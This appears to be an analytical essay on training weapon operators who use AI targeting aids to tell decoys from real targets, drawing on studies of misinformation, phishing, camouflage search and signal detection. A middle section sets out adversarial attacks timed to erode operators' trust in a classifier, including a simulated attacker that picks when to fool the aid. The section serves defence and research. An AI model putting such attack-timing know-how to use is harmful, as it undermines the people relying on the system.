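*Bad News* teaches people how deceivers work, but players don't practice sorting true items from false ones. Leder and colleagues (2024) added feedback exercises to the game to test whether such practice helps. Seabrooke and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 2,558 people, the ability to tell true items from false ones rose by 0.06 standard deviations among those who did the exercises and did not measurably change among those who only played. Suspicion of all headlines rose by 0.16 standard deviations with the exercises and 0.35 without them. The feedback may therefore have done more to limit blanket distrust than to improve recognition.

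Two further experiments in the series gave mixed results. In one, with 882 people, discrimination rose by 0.19 standard deviations and people became slightly less suspicious overall. In the other, with 419 people, neither measure changed significantly. Neither experiment had a comparison group, and people rated the same headlines before and after the training, so they may have remembered some of them.

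A 2023 experiment by Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues tested practice more directly. It used inductive learning, in which people work out the differences between categories from many examples. Before a final test, the 282 American participants practiced this way with or without game features, played the game *Bad News*, or did nothing. The groups did not detectably differ in how well they told true news from fake. Practice with examples is a reasonable idea, but its results are inconsistent, at least for news.

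One reason may be that false headlines have few features in common. People can learn from examples that inflatable tanks lack heat and tracks, but no similar physical sign distinguishes a false claim about a vaccine from a true one. Practice could therefore help people spot decoys more than it helps them spot false news, although nobody has compared the two.

The analysis of 30 experiments also found no significant effect of feedback, but this is weak evidence. The supplement to *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* lists only 57 people who received feedback alone. Financial incentives, tested on 1,246 people, improved discrimination without changing the criterion, so some mistakes about news may come from lack of effort. Weapon operators probably try harder than volunteers in an online survey, so incentives may help them less.

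In the same analysis, discrimination (d′) had improved three to four weeks later, but this does not appear to be a delayed benefit of training. According to the supplement, d′ in the comparison groups was about 0.18 higher after four weeks than just after the experiment, while the change among inoculated people was about 0.22 lower than that. People may have got better at the test by taking it again, or the less able participants may have dropped out. Anyone who retests operators a month after an exercise without a comparison group could mistake the same effect for lasting skill.

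### Phishing training at work

Detailed feedback improved discrimination in the laboratory phishing experiments described earlier. Employers run the same kind of training on a much larger scale by sending staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and showing a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 such campaigns involving 19,341 employees at a large university between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20 percent also clicked in the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not clicked. Most of this difference arose because some employees are more prone to click than others. After adjusting for that and for earlier behavior, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training advice raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points on average.

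The repeated clicking was stronger when two successive emails used similar methods of persuasion, the opposite of what one would expect if people had learned to recognize the method. The clicking largely disappeared after advice pages that used an emotional appeal or a rule of thumb, or that explicitly urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked the giveaways in the email made it slightly worse. This is a problem for instructors, who would naturally mark up a picture of a decoy in the same way, and it seems to conflict with the laboratory results on detailed feedback. But there were only 17 pages, each with a different email, so the emails may account for some of the difference.

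Employees who engaged with the advice page were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that making a mistake without consequences can embolden people. Accepting a decoy in a simulation has no real consequences either, so trainees could learn that such mistakes don't matter much. Showing them in a debriefing what the wasted missile would have hit might help, though this is untested.

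These data can't show whether training makes employees distrust all email, because the logs cover only simulated phishing. An employee who stopped clicking any email links would have a perfect record. No large field study appears to have counted the genuine emails that employees ignore or report after training, though an employer with a button for reporting suspicious messages could at least count the genuine emails reported.

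People can also have a low click rate overall and still miss some kinds of deception. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) tested phishing websites that attackers or researchers had altered to get past detection software. Untrained participants recognized 88 percent of the genuine pages as genuine. They recognized 85 percent of the altered pages with typing errors as phishing, but only 50 to 56 percent of pages with three other kinds of alteration. d′ was about 2.2 for typing errors and 1.2 to 1.3 for the other three. Pages that attackers had used on the real web fell in between, at 63 percent. If most decoys in an exercise had an obvious flaw, operators could likewise get a high average score while still accepting about half of the better decoys.

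### Learning to see through camouflage

Longer practice has improved discrimination in a task that is visually closer to targeting. In *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning*, people practiced finding a camouflaged object in an image until they reached a set standard, which took about 43 blocks of trials over 11 days on average. Their d′ rose steadily while their false alarms fell, a combination that a shift in criterion alone cannot produce.

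The amount of practice may explain much of the difference from the mammogram experiment, in which training lasted half an hour at most. The tasks were also different, because people looking for camouflage had to find an object that was in the picture, whereas the radiologists had to decide whether what they could see was genuine. The camouflage results are therefore more relevant to tanks hidden under nets than to inflatable decoys.

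The study found that camouflage training can reduce "satisfaction of search", the tendency to miss a second target after finding the first. This could help an operator who has recognized a dummy launcher and needs to keep looking for the real one nearby. However, the researchers describe their work as a proof of principle, and it involved neither a targeting aid nor an opponent.

In *Training and Transfer of Training in Rapid Visual Search for Camouflaged Targets*, Boot, Neider and Kramer tested whether skill at finding camouflaged objects extends to objects that people have not practiced on. One group practiced finding camouflaged objects, and another practiced with the same objects on a plain background. Both groups then searched for new objects in new camouflage, so any advantage for the first group had to come from practice with camouflage rather than from knowing the objects.

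*On the Hunt* reports that such practice has transferred to new targets in simple displays, and offers two possible explanations. People may learn to scan a scene more efficiently, which should help them find any hidden object, or they may learn what particular targets look like, which should help only with those targets. Eye tracking can distinguish the two by measuring how long people take to look at the target and how long they then take to decide. An opponent could make an operator's knowledge of one camouflage net useless by buying another, but faster scanning would still help.

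### Time, expertise and the aid's label

None of the training experiments described above showed people a classifier's answer as they judged. The radiologists, for example, saw only the mammogram, not the software's diagnosis. But an operator sees a box labeled "launcher," and the virtual drone experiment suggests how strongly a wrong cue can mislead people. Someone who has learned to recognize dummies in plain photographs may therefore recognize fewer of them on a targeting screen.

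For some deceptions, though, the label can help. Zhou and colleagues point out that an expert may easily catch an image with invisible changes, because the picture still looks the same and the software's wrong answer doesn't match it. If a patch makes the aid label a tank as a bus, the operator can see the contradiction without noticing the patch. With an inflatable tank, the label and the picture agree. Practice on unlabeled images would leave out the label, which is the most useful cue for catching the mislabeled tank and the strongest source of error with the inflatable one.

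The effect of time pressure is harder to judge because the radiologists worked at their own pace. Reader 4, the most accurate, spent about six seconds on each image in the final test. Readers 2 and 5 spent about 18 seconds and did much worse. People who recognize a fake at a glance may lose little accuracy when reports arrive quickly, but few of the radiologists could do that. An operator who depends on a deliberate check, such as opening the thermal image and comparing it with the radar, will lose more. The news experiments offer little evidence on time pressure. In Seabrooke and colleagues' study, for instance, participants had unlimited time for each headline.

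Zhou and colleagues suspect that less experienced radiologists benefit less from their kind of training, and the one beginner did get worse. One person is very little evidence, and among the other four, longer experience did not go with better recognition. Their suspicion is still plausible, because someone who doesn't yet know how much real mammograms vary can't tell whether an odd feature is a sign of tampering. A new operator with eight hours of instruction may have the same problem with real tanks, and would probably need to see many of them, including cold, dirty and half-hidden ones, before practice with dummies could do much good.

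## When the opponent's aim is to make operators distrust the aid

Some of the radiologists and *Bad News* players became more suspicious of everything, which was unintended. An opponent might want operators to react the same way. An operator who rejects every report from the aid never fires at a decoy, but also lets every real target pass unharmed unless they search the imagery by hand, which loses the speed that the aid provides.

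Deceivers more often want the enemy to believe them than to become distrustful. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) quotes the U.S. Army's manual as describing deceptions that leave an enemy commander "especially certain and very wrong." Before D-Day, for example, the Allies encouraged the Germans to expect a landing near Calais, and German commanders kept their reserves there while the Allies landed in Normandy.

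Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, two U.S. Army officers, recount that operation in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*. They also suggest that commanders could make an enemy's AI systems ineffective and "break their trust in those systems and tools." They propose, among other methods, flooding the AI with false signals and showing it things unlike its training data, but they don't explain when this would cause distrust. An opponent who wants distrust needs the operator to notice the aid's error, because a false signal that fools both the aid and the operator leaves the operator's trust intact.

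It is unclear whether any military pursues this aim. The Chinese writing that Defense One describes discusses making an enemy's AI pursue phantom targets and overloading its computers, not changing what operators think of the AI. But according to the RAND study described earlier, enough decoys would force a unit to ignore its AI, so distrust could result even if the opponent only meant to waste the unit's time.

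### What it costs to reject a correct aid

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. No opponent had tried to make them doubt the system. The case shows that rejecting an aid's output isn't always the cautious choice, because wrongly rejecting a "civilian" label can kill civilians.

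Some operators may distrust their aid before an opponent does anything. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of "Black Box Warfare," a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. The researchers found strong algorithm aversion (a tendency to prefer one's own judgment to a program's advice), especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Some of this reluctance may have been justified, because acting on a wrong label does more harm when many civilians are nearby.

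*What is Human in Judgment?* found that 236 West Point cadets relied on advice more appropriately than 702 comparable members of the public. But the cadets were identifying aircraft in a survey and had no collateral damage to consider. An opponent would probably need fewer decoys to discourage a unit that already doubts its aid than one that uses it well.

### A model of trust under attack

Researchers who attack classifiers have rarely studied the people who use them. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. They narrowed the list to 5,719 with keywords such as "human" and "trust", then used software to compare the abstracts with descriptions of six human topics and checked the results by hand. Only nine papers dealt meaningfully with any of the topics. Four concerned trust, and none concerned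 the effect on people's decisions. Although the exact count depends on how closely an abstract had to match a description, and the list covers a single archive of preprints, the search shows that these topics have clearly been neglected.

Fan and colleagues then modeled a person who works through a series of tasks with an aid. The person's reliance on the aid is a number, *r*. If *r* is at or above a threshold, the person adopts the aid's answer, and otherwise they use their own judgment. After each task, they grade the aid's performance, and *r* moves toward the grade:

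new *r* = α × old *r* + (1 − α) × grade

Here α is the weight of past experience. The full model also includes the person's self-confidence and the task's risk, complexity and time pressure, but the analysis of timing leaves these out.

In the simulation, α was 0.8, the threshold 0.7 and the starting value of *r* 0.8. Suppose the person grades an obviously false report 0.1 and a correct one 0.9. One false report lowers *r* to 0.66, so the person ignores the aid on the next task. If the aid is right that time, *r* rises to 0.71 and the person relies on it again. Two false reports in a row lower *r* to 0.55, and the person then relies on the aid again only after it has been right three times.

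The attacker knows how the person will react and chooses which tasks to attack to cause as many wrong final decisions as possible. Fan and colleagues assumed an aid that is right 80 percent of the time and a person who is right 90 percent of the time. The table applies their formula for a single attack to ten tasks, first with those figures and then with the two reversed. In both their analysis and the table, a person who catches an early attack is assumed never to rely on the aid again.

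| Attack | Wrong decisions if the person is better than the aid | Wrong decisions if the aid is better than the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| On the first task | 19% | 28% |
| On the last task | 28% | 19% |

An early attack does the most damage when the aid is better than the person, but it helps the defender slightly when the person is better, because the person stops using an inferior tool. An opponent therefore gains from provoking distrust when operators do much worse without the aid, as they probably would if they had to search thousands of images in an hour.

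Fan and colleagues also simulated zero to ten attacks over ten tasks. Two attacks did the most harm. Adding more made little difference or even reduced the harm, because the simulated people had stopped relying on the aid. Two attacks were most effective when one came at the beginning and one at the end, so that correct answers in between could restore trust, and least effective when they came in a row. Attacks did more harm when the simulated people were less accurate or more willing to trust the aid.

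The study had no human participants. Its simulated attacks could fool the aid but never the person, so it did not cover decoys that fool both. The mathematical analysis is also inconsistent about recovery, because trust never returns after a single early attack but does return between an early attack and a late one.

The finding that more attacks don't always help applies to an attacker who needs the person to believe the next false answer. An opponent who wants distrust has a reason to keep attacking. With the grades used above, if every second report were false, *r* would stay below the threshold from the second false report onward.

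### Attacks on trust tested with people

In 2023, Lu, Li and colleagues tested attacks meant to reduce people's reliance on a classifier (*Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*). For each photograph of a bird, 225 online participants named the species, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers altered 5 of the first 16 images so that the classifier named the wrong species. For some participants they chose images that people find easy, and for others they chose at random. The classifier was right in all ten tasks that followed, so any final answer that differed from its answer was wrong.

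People who had seen the classifier fail on easy images agreed with it less often in those ten tasks (p = 0.031). They also reported lower trust in it, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The type of wrong answer, a random species or the least likely one, made no measurable difference.

This fits the idea that an opponent can damage trust most with a decoy that the operator easily recognizes, but the evidence is modest. The choice of images explained only about 2 percent of the variation in agreement. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often people switched to the classifier's answer after first giving a different one, which measures more directly whether they accepted its advice. All participants experienced attacks, so the experiment can't show how much the attacks reduced reliance overall.

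Lu and colleagues also wrote a program that estimates a person's trust from their past decisions and works out whether another attack is worth the downside. It did better than simpler strategies when the downside was moderate, but the researchers tested it only on simulated people. It was designed for an attacker who can see every acceptance and rejection, whereas an opponent in the field usually sees only the strikes. To defend against such attacks, Lu and colleagues suggest making the classifier especially robust on cases that people find easy, or using those cases as traps to detect an attacker.

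A second experiment tested how trust changes over a longer series of answers. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong, in random order. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. The attacker aimed to preserve trust in wrong answers. When people based their rating on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

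The researchers counted an attack as detected if a wrong answer was rated 3 or lower. Average trust in the next answer was 4.1 after one detected attack and nearly 2.0 after ten in a row. It rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8 as the run of honest answers grew to ten. They conclude that repeated detection reduces trust and that runs of honest answers restore it.

The size of these changes is doubtful. Someone who rates everything low will also produce a long run of "detected" attacks, so the lowest averages may describe unusually skeptical people rather than people who lost trust. The honest runs are even harder to interpret. With 10 correct answers shuffled among 30 wrong ones, it is extremely unlikely that anyone saw all ten in a row, so the long runs probably include wrong answers that people rated highly. Whether the previous answer was right had almost no effect on the next rating, and average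 trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 over the session. The participants were not trained professionals, so weapon operators might react differently.

Explanations could still matter for a targeting aid. The abstract of "Black Box Warfare" reports that adding them reduced algorithm aversion. But an opponent who controlled the explanations could make a false label more convincing.

### A few bad decoys, then the real vehicles

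Suppose an opponent needs to move 30 rocket launchers along a road in 15 minutes. On each of the two nights before, it puts three crude inflatable decoys in open fields, with no heaters or tracks. The aid labels all six as launchers, and the operator rejects them, as the opponent intended.

On the third night, the aid correctly reports all 30 real launchers. The table compares an operator who still uses the aid normally with one who has come to distrust it. The wrongful rejection rates come from groups A and B in the earlier example, and the checking times are invented.

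| | Normal use | Blanket distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each report | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Reports judged in 15 minutes | 30 | 15 |
| Share of real launchers wrongly rejected | 12% | 32% |
| Launchers accepted as targets | About 26 | About 10 |

Six cheap inflatable decoys have saved about 16 launchers. The slower checks alone would have saved about 13, and the extra rejections alone about 6.

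An operator who has learned to reject everything the aid flags would get a perfect score if the exercise ended after a run of decoys. Training therefore needs to continue with real targets after the decoys.

Operators also need to learn which of the aid's other reports a decoy gives them reason to doubt. Finding a cold inflatable in a field is a good reason to check parked launchers for heat, but not to doubt a launcher driving along a road, because an inflatable can't drive. An operator who understands this can become more suspicious of parked vehicles and still quickly accept reports of moving ones. That may take practice, since experiments have had mixed results on whether distrust of one function spreads to others.

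Obvious decoys also put operators on their guard, which makes it harder for the opponent to fool them with good ones later. An opponent who has built convincing dummies may prefer that operators keep trusting the aid.

### When temporary distrust is the right response

Signal detection theory supports distrusting an aid while an opponent is deceiving it, if the share of deceived cases has really risen. A lower criterion for rejecting reports is then justified. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the share rises from 5 to 30 percent, the likelihood ratio needed to reject a report falls from 19 to about 2.3. The tank without heat in the earlier example had a ratio of 6, so an operator should accept that report in normal times and reject it during the attack.

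Ignoring the aid completely requires a stronger justification. Let *e*_A be the aid's error rate without an attack, *e*_H the operator's error rate without the aid, and *q* the share of the aid's outputs that the opponent has made false. If all errors are equally harmful, ignoring the aid is better than accepting everything from it when

*q* > (*e*_H − *e*_A) / (1 − *e*_A)

Suppose the aid normally errs 10 percent of the time. An operator who would err 20 percent of the time alone should stop using it once the opponent falsifies more than about 11 percent of its outputs. If there is too much imagery to search by hand and the operator would err 60 percent of the time alone, that threshold rises to about 56 percent. The argument for temporary distrust is therefore strongest when the operator has another good way to find targets, or has time to wait for one, and weak when the aid is still better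 than the alternative even under attack.

Operators also have to stop distrusting the aid when the attack ends, but an operator who ignores it won't notice that it has become reliable again, so somebody has to keep checking a sample of its outputs. Even then, it would take 26 randomly chosen outputs with no deceptions to be 95 percent confident that deceptions make up less than 11 percent of all outputs. The opponent may also have stopped only to let trust recover, since attacking, waiting and attacking again was the best plan in the simulation by Fan and colleagues. Operators would have a better reason to trust the aid again if its developers had fixed the weakness, for example by retraining the classifier until it no longer labeled captured inflatables as launchers.

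## An exercise designed to teach recognition and to test for it

In 2024, 32 American intelligence analysts got better at telling photographs from AI-generated images after a half-hour lesson, without becoming measurably more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that d′, which measures discrimination, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003). The criterion, which measures bias toward one answer, fell by 0.12, which was not statistically significant. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 more after it. In the lesson, an expert showed them 50 generated images and 7 real ones and pointed out flaws such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows. No control group judged both sets without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the gain. The analysts also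 had no software whose judgments they could accept or overrule.

Kamali and colleagues also state that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because analysts recognized more of the real photographs. Both claims seem to result from an error in the analysis. Half of the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. In that design, the number the researchers reported as the lesson's effect is twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Their published averages imply that accuracy rose from 72 to 78 percent on set A and from 68 to 73 percent on set B. After the lesson, analysts recognized about 8 percentage points more of the generated images and 3 points more of the real ones. The figures for d′ and c average over both orders, so the error doesn't affect them.

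### A training schedule

A training schedule for weapon operators could combine the methods that worked in these experiments, although nobody has tested this combination. The six sessions below have 100 cases each. At 45 seconds per case, they take seven and a half hours in total, nearly as long as the Army's eight-hour operator course for Maven.

| Session | Deceived cases | Conditions | Feedback |
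|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Real vehicles in many states, empty areas, ordinary errors | After every case |
| 2 | 50 | No time limit; paired examples | After every case, with an explanation |
| 3 | 50 | A second sensor for every doubtful case | After every case, with an explanation |
| 4 | 25 | An opposing force that adapts; some busy periods | After every ten cases |
| 5 | 10 | Decoys of unfamiliar makes; more busy periods | In the debriefing |
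| 6 | 0 to 10, varying between runs | Normal workload | In the debriefing |

Operators start with real vehicles because they can't recognize a fake until they know how much real ones vary. The seven real photographs in the analysts' lesson had flaws too, such as blur from compression, so that analysts would learn that a flaw doesn't prove an image is fake. The military equivalent is a real tank that is cold and muddy, with no track marks behind it because rain has washed them away. Every later session also includes cases without deception, since the students who trained only on dangerous bags later raised false alarms on many harmless ones.

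From the second session on, half of the deceived cases are decoys and half are hidden vehicles, because in the Berlin experiments practice with one kind of failure did not measurably improve how well people checked for the other.

The paired examples show a dummy beside a real vehicle in the same condition, such as a cold inflatable beside a cold tank. If the real tank were hot, operators would learn to look for heat. Operators should judge the dummy before they see the pair, and an instructor should then explain the difference. The radiologists who only looked at pairs of mammograms, with no explanation or test, hardly improved. Kamali and colleagues cite two other experiments that support this approach. In one, by Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, pictures with explanations helped people more than practice with feedback. In the other, by Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg, a written checklist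 without pictures produced no significant improvement.

The analysts also learned to ask whether each image showed signs of AI and whether it showed anything that AI usually can't produce. Operators could similarly ask what looks wrong with a tank, and then what it does that a dummy could hardly imitate, such as driving up a bank. The second question helps them accept a real target that looks odd.

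In the third session, operators open a second sensor whenever they have doubts and say aloud what it shows before they decide. This should help counter the "looking-but-not-seeing" that the Berlin researchers found. The sensor that exposes the decoy should vary, or operators will rely on a single check, as the operator in the earlier vignette relied on heat.

Feedback has to cover both kinds of mistake. An operator who rejects a real launcher should see it fire a few minutes later, since in war that mistake usually goes unnoticed. Explanations probably matter more than penalties. *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* (Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez, 2024) compared 296 people who earned a point for each correct answer with 297 who also lost a point for each wrong one. The penalty made no measurable difference to how well people told phishing emails from genuine ones, or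 to how readily they called an email phishing.

The same experiments support reducing the share of decoys over time. The criterion rose slightly when a quarter of the training emails were phishing and fell when half or three quarters were. People trained with the two higher shares also became more overconfident. It is therefore risky to end training while half the cases involve deception, but starting at that share gives operators practice efficiently. They meet 100 deceptions in sessions 2 and 3, and would need 2,000 cases to meet as many at a share of 5 percent.

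Airport screeners in a study by Wolfe and colleagues found more banned objects when the objects were common, and stayed better at finding them when they became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The article doesn't mention false alarms, so the screeners may simply have become more suspicious. The later sessions give feedback less often because feedback after every decision also teaches people how common decoys are in the exercise.

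### A trial with three groups

A trial of this schedule needs three groups of randomly assigned operators. The first follows the schedule. The second judges the same number of cases with the same kind of feedback but meets no deceptions, and instead gets a briefing on decoys and hidden vehicles. The third gets the same practice as the second, without the briefing. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the briefing, and comparing the first and second shows what experience with deceptions adds. If operators from the same unit are likely to discuss the training with each other, each unit should be assigned to a single group.

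Every operator takes a test before training, right after it and about six weeks later, without feedback. Each test uses a different set of cases, and the order of the sets varies between operators. The sets need to be about equally difficult, because differences in difficulty can hide the effect of training. In a workplace test, Rozema and Davis (2025) found phishing training ineffective, while the share of people who clicked rose from 7 percent to 15 percent as the emails became harder to recognize.

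The tests include decoys from the training, new decoys and cases without deception. Studies by Madhavan and colleagues show why the new decoys are necessary. When students were tested on the same objects they had trained on, the group that had seen only dangerous bags raised false alarms on 8 percent of harmless ones, compared with 4 and 2 percent in the other groups. These differences were not significant. An excess of false alarms appeared only with new objects.

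Testing operators with new decoys also measures how much they have merely memorized. In McCarley, Kramer and colleagues' *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, 16 people searched X-ray images of bags for knives, which were in 20 percent of the bags. They found 71 percent of the knives in the first session, 80 percent in the fourth, and 76 percent in a fifth session with unfamiliar knives. False alarms stayed at 4 or 5 percent throughout. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 in the first session, 2.6 in the fourth and 2.5 in the fifth, so roughly two thirds of the gain carried over to the new knives.

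Eye tracking showed that practice made people better at recognizing a knife they had looked at, but no more likely to look at it. A trial should therefore calculate d′ separately for reports and for areas the aid left unmarked. For unmarked areas, *H* is the share of hidden vehicles for which the operator starts a search, and *F* is the share of empty areas the operator searches.

### What each result would mean

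The table extends the invented example of groups A and B to new decoys and adds a third outcome, in which operators memorize particular decoys. In all three outcomes, operators reject 70 percent of familiar decoys after training.

| Result | Familiar decoys rejected | New decoys rejected | Real targets rejected | d′ for familiar and new decoys | c for familiar and new decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
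| Before training | 40% | 40% | 10% | 1.03, 1.03 | 0.77, 0.77 |
| Recognition | 70% | 62% | 12% | 1.70, 1.48 | 0.33, 0.43 |
| Blanket distrust | 70% | 70% | 32% | 0.99, 0.99 | −0.03, −0.03 |
| Memory of particular decoys | 70% | 40% | 10% | 1.81, 1.03 | 0.38, 0.77 |

Recognition raises d′ for both kinds of decoy, memory raises it only for familiar ones, and blanket distrust lowers c instead.

A lower c alone doesn't show distrust. The formula for c includes both the share of real targets operators reject and the share of decoys they catch, so in the last row c for familiar decoys falls from 0.77 to 0.38 even though operators reject no more real targets than before. Reports of c therefore have to include the share of real targets rejected.

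Real results will probably combine several effects, such as better recognition and some distrust. Each group's change also has to be compared with the practice group's, since people may improve just by taking the test again. If the difference between groups appears right after training but is gone six weeks later, operators need refresher sessions.

### Why a realistic share of decoys measures poorly

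An operator's d′ is only an estimate, and its precision depends on how many cases of each kind the operator has judged. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices of the signal detection theory*, give a formula that Gourevitch and Galanter published in 1967. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in d′:

SE(d′) ≈ √( *H*(1 − *H*) / [*N*_D φ(z(*H*))²] + *F*(1 − *F*) / [*N*_H φ(z(*F*))²] )

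Here *N*_D is the number of deceived cases, *N*_H is the number of honest cases, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. For an operator with an *H* of 0.70 and an *F* of 0.12, as in group A earlier, the formula becomes

SE(d′) ≈ √(1.74 / *N*_D + 2.64 / *N*_H)

The standard error of d′ is about 0.30 with 50 deceived and 50 honest cases, and about 0.61 with 5 deceived and 95 honest cases. For the operator's d′ of 1.70, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.3 in the first test and from about 0.5 to 2.9 in the second. The second interval includes both an operator who can hardly recognize decoys and one who is excellent at it. With only five decoys, catching four instead of three raises d′ by 0.59.

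The formula is an approximation, and Suero and colleagues found that it can greatly overestimate the variance. They recommend Miller's exact method, which adds up the results for every possible number of decoys caught. That method gives about 0.57 for the test with five decoys, which is still far too imprecise to judge one person.

Combat training often includes too few targets of one type to measure performance on them precisely. *Examining cognition in action* describes a drill with 25 armed figures that participants should shoot and 5 unarmed ones they should not. One mistake with an unarmed figure changes the score for that category by 20 percentage points.

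Testing many operators helps because their chance errors tend to cancel out in the group average. Suppose that operators' true gains in d′ vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that a trial should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 between the average gains of two groups. With 50 deceived and 50 honest cases per test, each group needs about 34 operators. With 5 deceived and 95 honest cases, each group needs about 88. A trial with three groups would need 264 operators instead of 102, and more if whole units are assigned to groups together.

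The other remedy is to split each test into two blocks. The first has equal numbers of deceived and honest cases and measures d′, which changes little with the share of decoys. The second has a realistic share of decoys and measures *F*, the rate at which operators reject real targets, under those conditions. For this block, 95 honest cases are enough to estimate an *F* of 12 percent to within about 7 percentage points.

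The realistic block should come first, since a run of decoys could make operators more suspicious afterward. The order of cases within each block should also vary between operators. Hakim (2020) developed a test of how suspicious people find emails, and the model behind it includes the effect of recent emails on how people judge the current one.

One test takes about three hours at 45 seconds per case, with 50 familiar decoys, 50 new ones and 50 honest cases in the first kind of block and 100 cases in the second. Testing unmarked areas as thoroughly would double the time. A first trial might reasonably test only reports, as long as nobody takes its results as evidence about hidden vehicles.

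### A research agenda from 2008

Greitzer and Andrews (2008) proposed studying a closely related problem long before the current targeting aids existed. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, they asked how training could keep the expectation of seeing an enemy from leading soldiers to fire on their own side. For example, a pilot who hears that only the enemy is north of a river may fire too early at the first thing that appears there.

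Greitzer and Andrews also discuss an attack near Nasiriyah in Iraq, where a Marine captain gave two American pilots blanket approval to attack an area without realizing that dozens of Marines were in it. Ten Marines died under a mix of American and enemy fire. Greitzer and Andrews believe expectation played a major role, though they cite a news report and don't analyze the pilots' decisions.

In their view, soldiers in such cases already know what to look for, but stress and expectation distort how they interpret it, so more practice with the cues is not enough. They recommend scenarios with incomplete information and events that contradict trainees' assumptions, followed by detailed reviews of how trainees gathered information. Stress should start low and increase, because high stress interferes with learning. The schedule above does the same by leaving busy periods to later sessions.

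If every surprise turns out to be a decoy, operators will expect decoys, so some surprises should be real targets that look fake, such as a launcher that has stood in the same position for a week because it has broken down.

Greitzer and Andrews also listed questions for research. They called it an assumption that better training reduces these biases, and asked whether it does. They also asked whether soldiers who try to manage their emotions have less attention left for the decision, whether displays of friendly positions give soldiers more accurate expectations, and whether researchers can trust anecdotal reports of friendly fire. They had few valid answers to these questions and doubted that a simulation could reproduce the conditions of battle.

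Greitzer and Andrews also published the agenda as a chapter in a book on combat identification. No later study appears to have carried it out as a program, but some have addressed parts of it. Reitz examined how squads' identification skills carried over between classroom, virtual and field training. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel decided whether to shoot figures whose camouflage patterns were clear or degraded. Degraded patterns lowered d′ and made people more ready to shoot. Electric shocks had no measurable effect on either measure compared with harmless vibrations, so uncertainty may matter more than this kind of stress.

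*Deep-Breathing Biofeedback Trainability in a Virtual-Reality Action Game* addresses expectation more directly. Police trainers played a shooting game in which radio messages announced what a hostile person would probably look like. Their ability to tell hostile people from harmless ones (d′) improved over the sessions, and their criterion stayed cautious. But the harmless people they shot were more often those whose build matched the message. Overall discrimination can therefore improve while an expectation still influences who gets shot. None of these studies tested whether training removes the effect of a false expectation.

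### Operators who expect tricks

Operators in an exercise know that somebody may be trying to fool them, but in the field they may go weeks without thinking about it, so their response bias (c) in an exercise is a poor guide to their bias in the field. Discrimination (d′) is less vulnerable, but it will also fall if operators who check every report carefully during a test stop doing so on an ordinary shift. The employees in Rozema and Davis's workplace test were dealing with their usual email, which may be one reason the training helped so little.

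Comparing groups solves only part of this problem. All operators in the trial know they are being tested, but those who have spent five sessions with decoys probably expect more decoys than the others do. Asking everyone before each test how many deceptions they expect would show the size of that difference. A stronger test would be to include a few decoys in a later exercise that has another announced purpose, such as practicing communications, and involves no live weapons. There would be too few cases to calculate d′ for one operator, but enough across a hundred operators to compare the groups.

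Trainers can also check whether their decoys are realistic. In Hakim's test, the phishing emails that had worked best in the real world also fooled the most people in the laboratory. If the decoys that fool the most operators in an exercise also drew the most fire at the front, the exercise probably measures a relevant skill, though operators may still be more or less suspicious overall than they would be in combat.

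Scoring can create suspicion too. Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues (2007), in *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability*, gave 40 people tests in which between 25 and 100 percent of the web pages were phishing. The number of pages people called phishing had no detectable relation to the actual number. After reading educational material, people called substantially more pages phishing, but the number was still unrelated to the actual number. Forty people are too few to rule out a modest improvement in ability, but a test that counted only correctly identified phishing pages would have made the material look successful.

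An exercise that counts only caught decoys has the same fault, since groups A and B would tie and an operator who rejects everything would get a perfect score. If operators lose a point for every mistake in a test with 50 decoys and 50 real targets, group A loses 21 points, group B loses 31 and the operator who rejects everything loses 50. When accepting a decoy and rejecting a real target are not equally serious, instructors should weight each mistake by its seriousness and tell operators the weights before the exercise starts.
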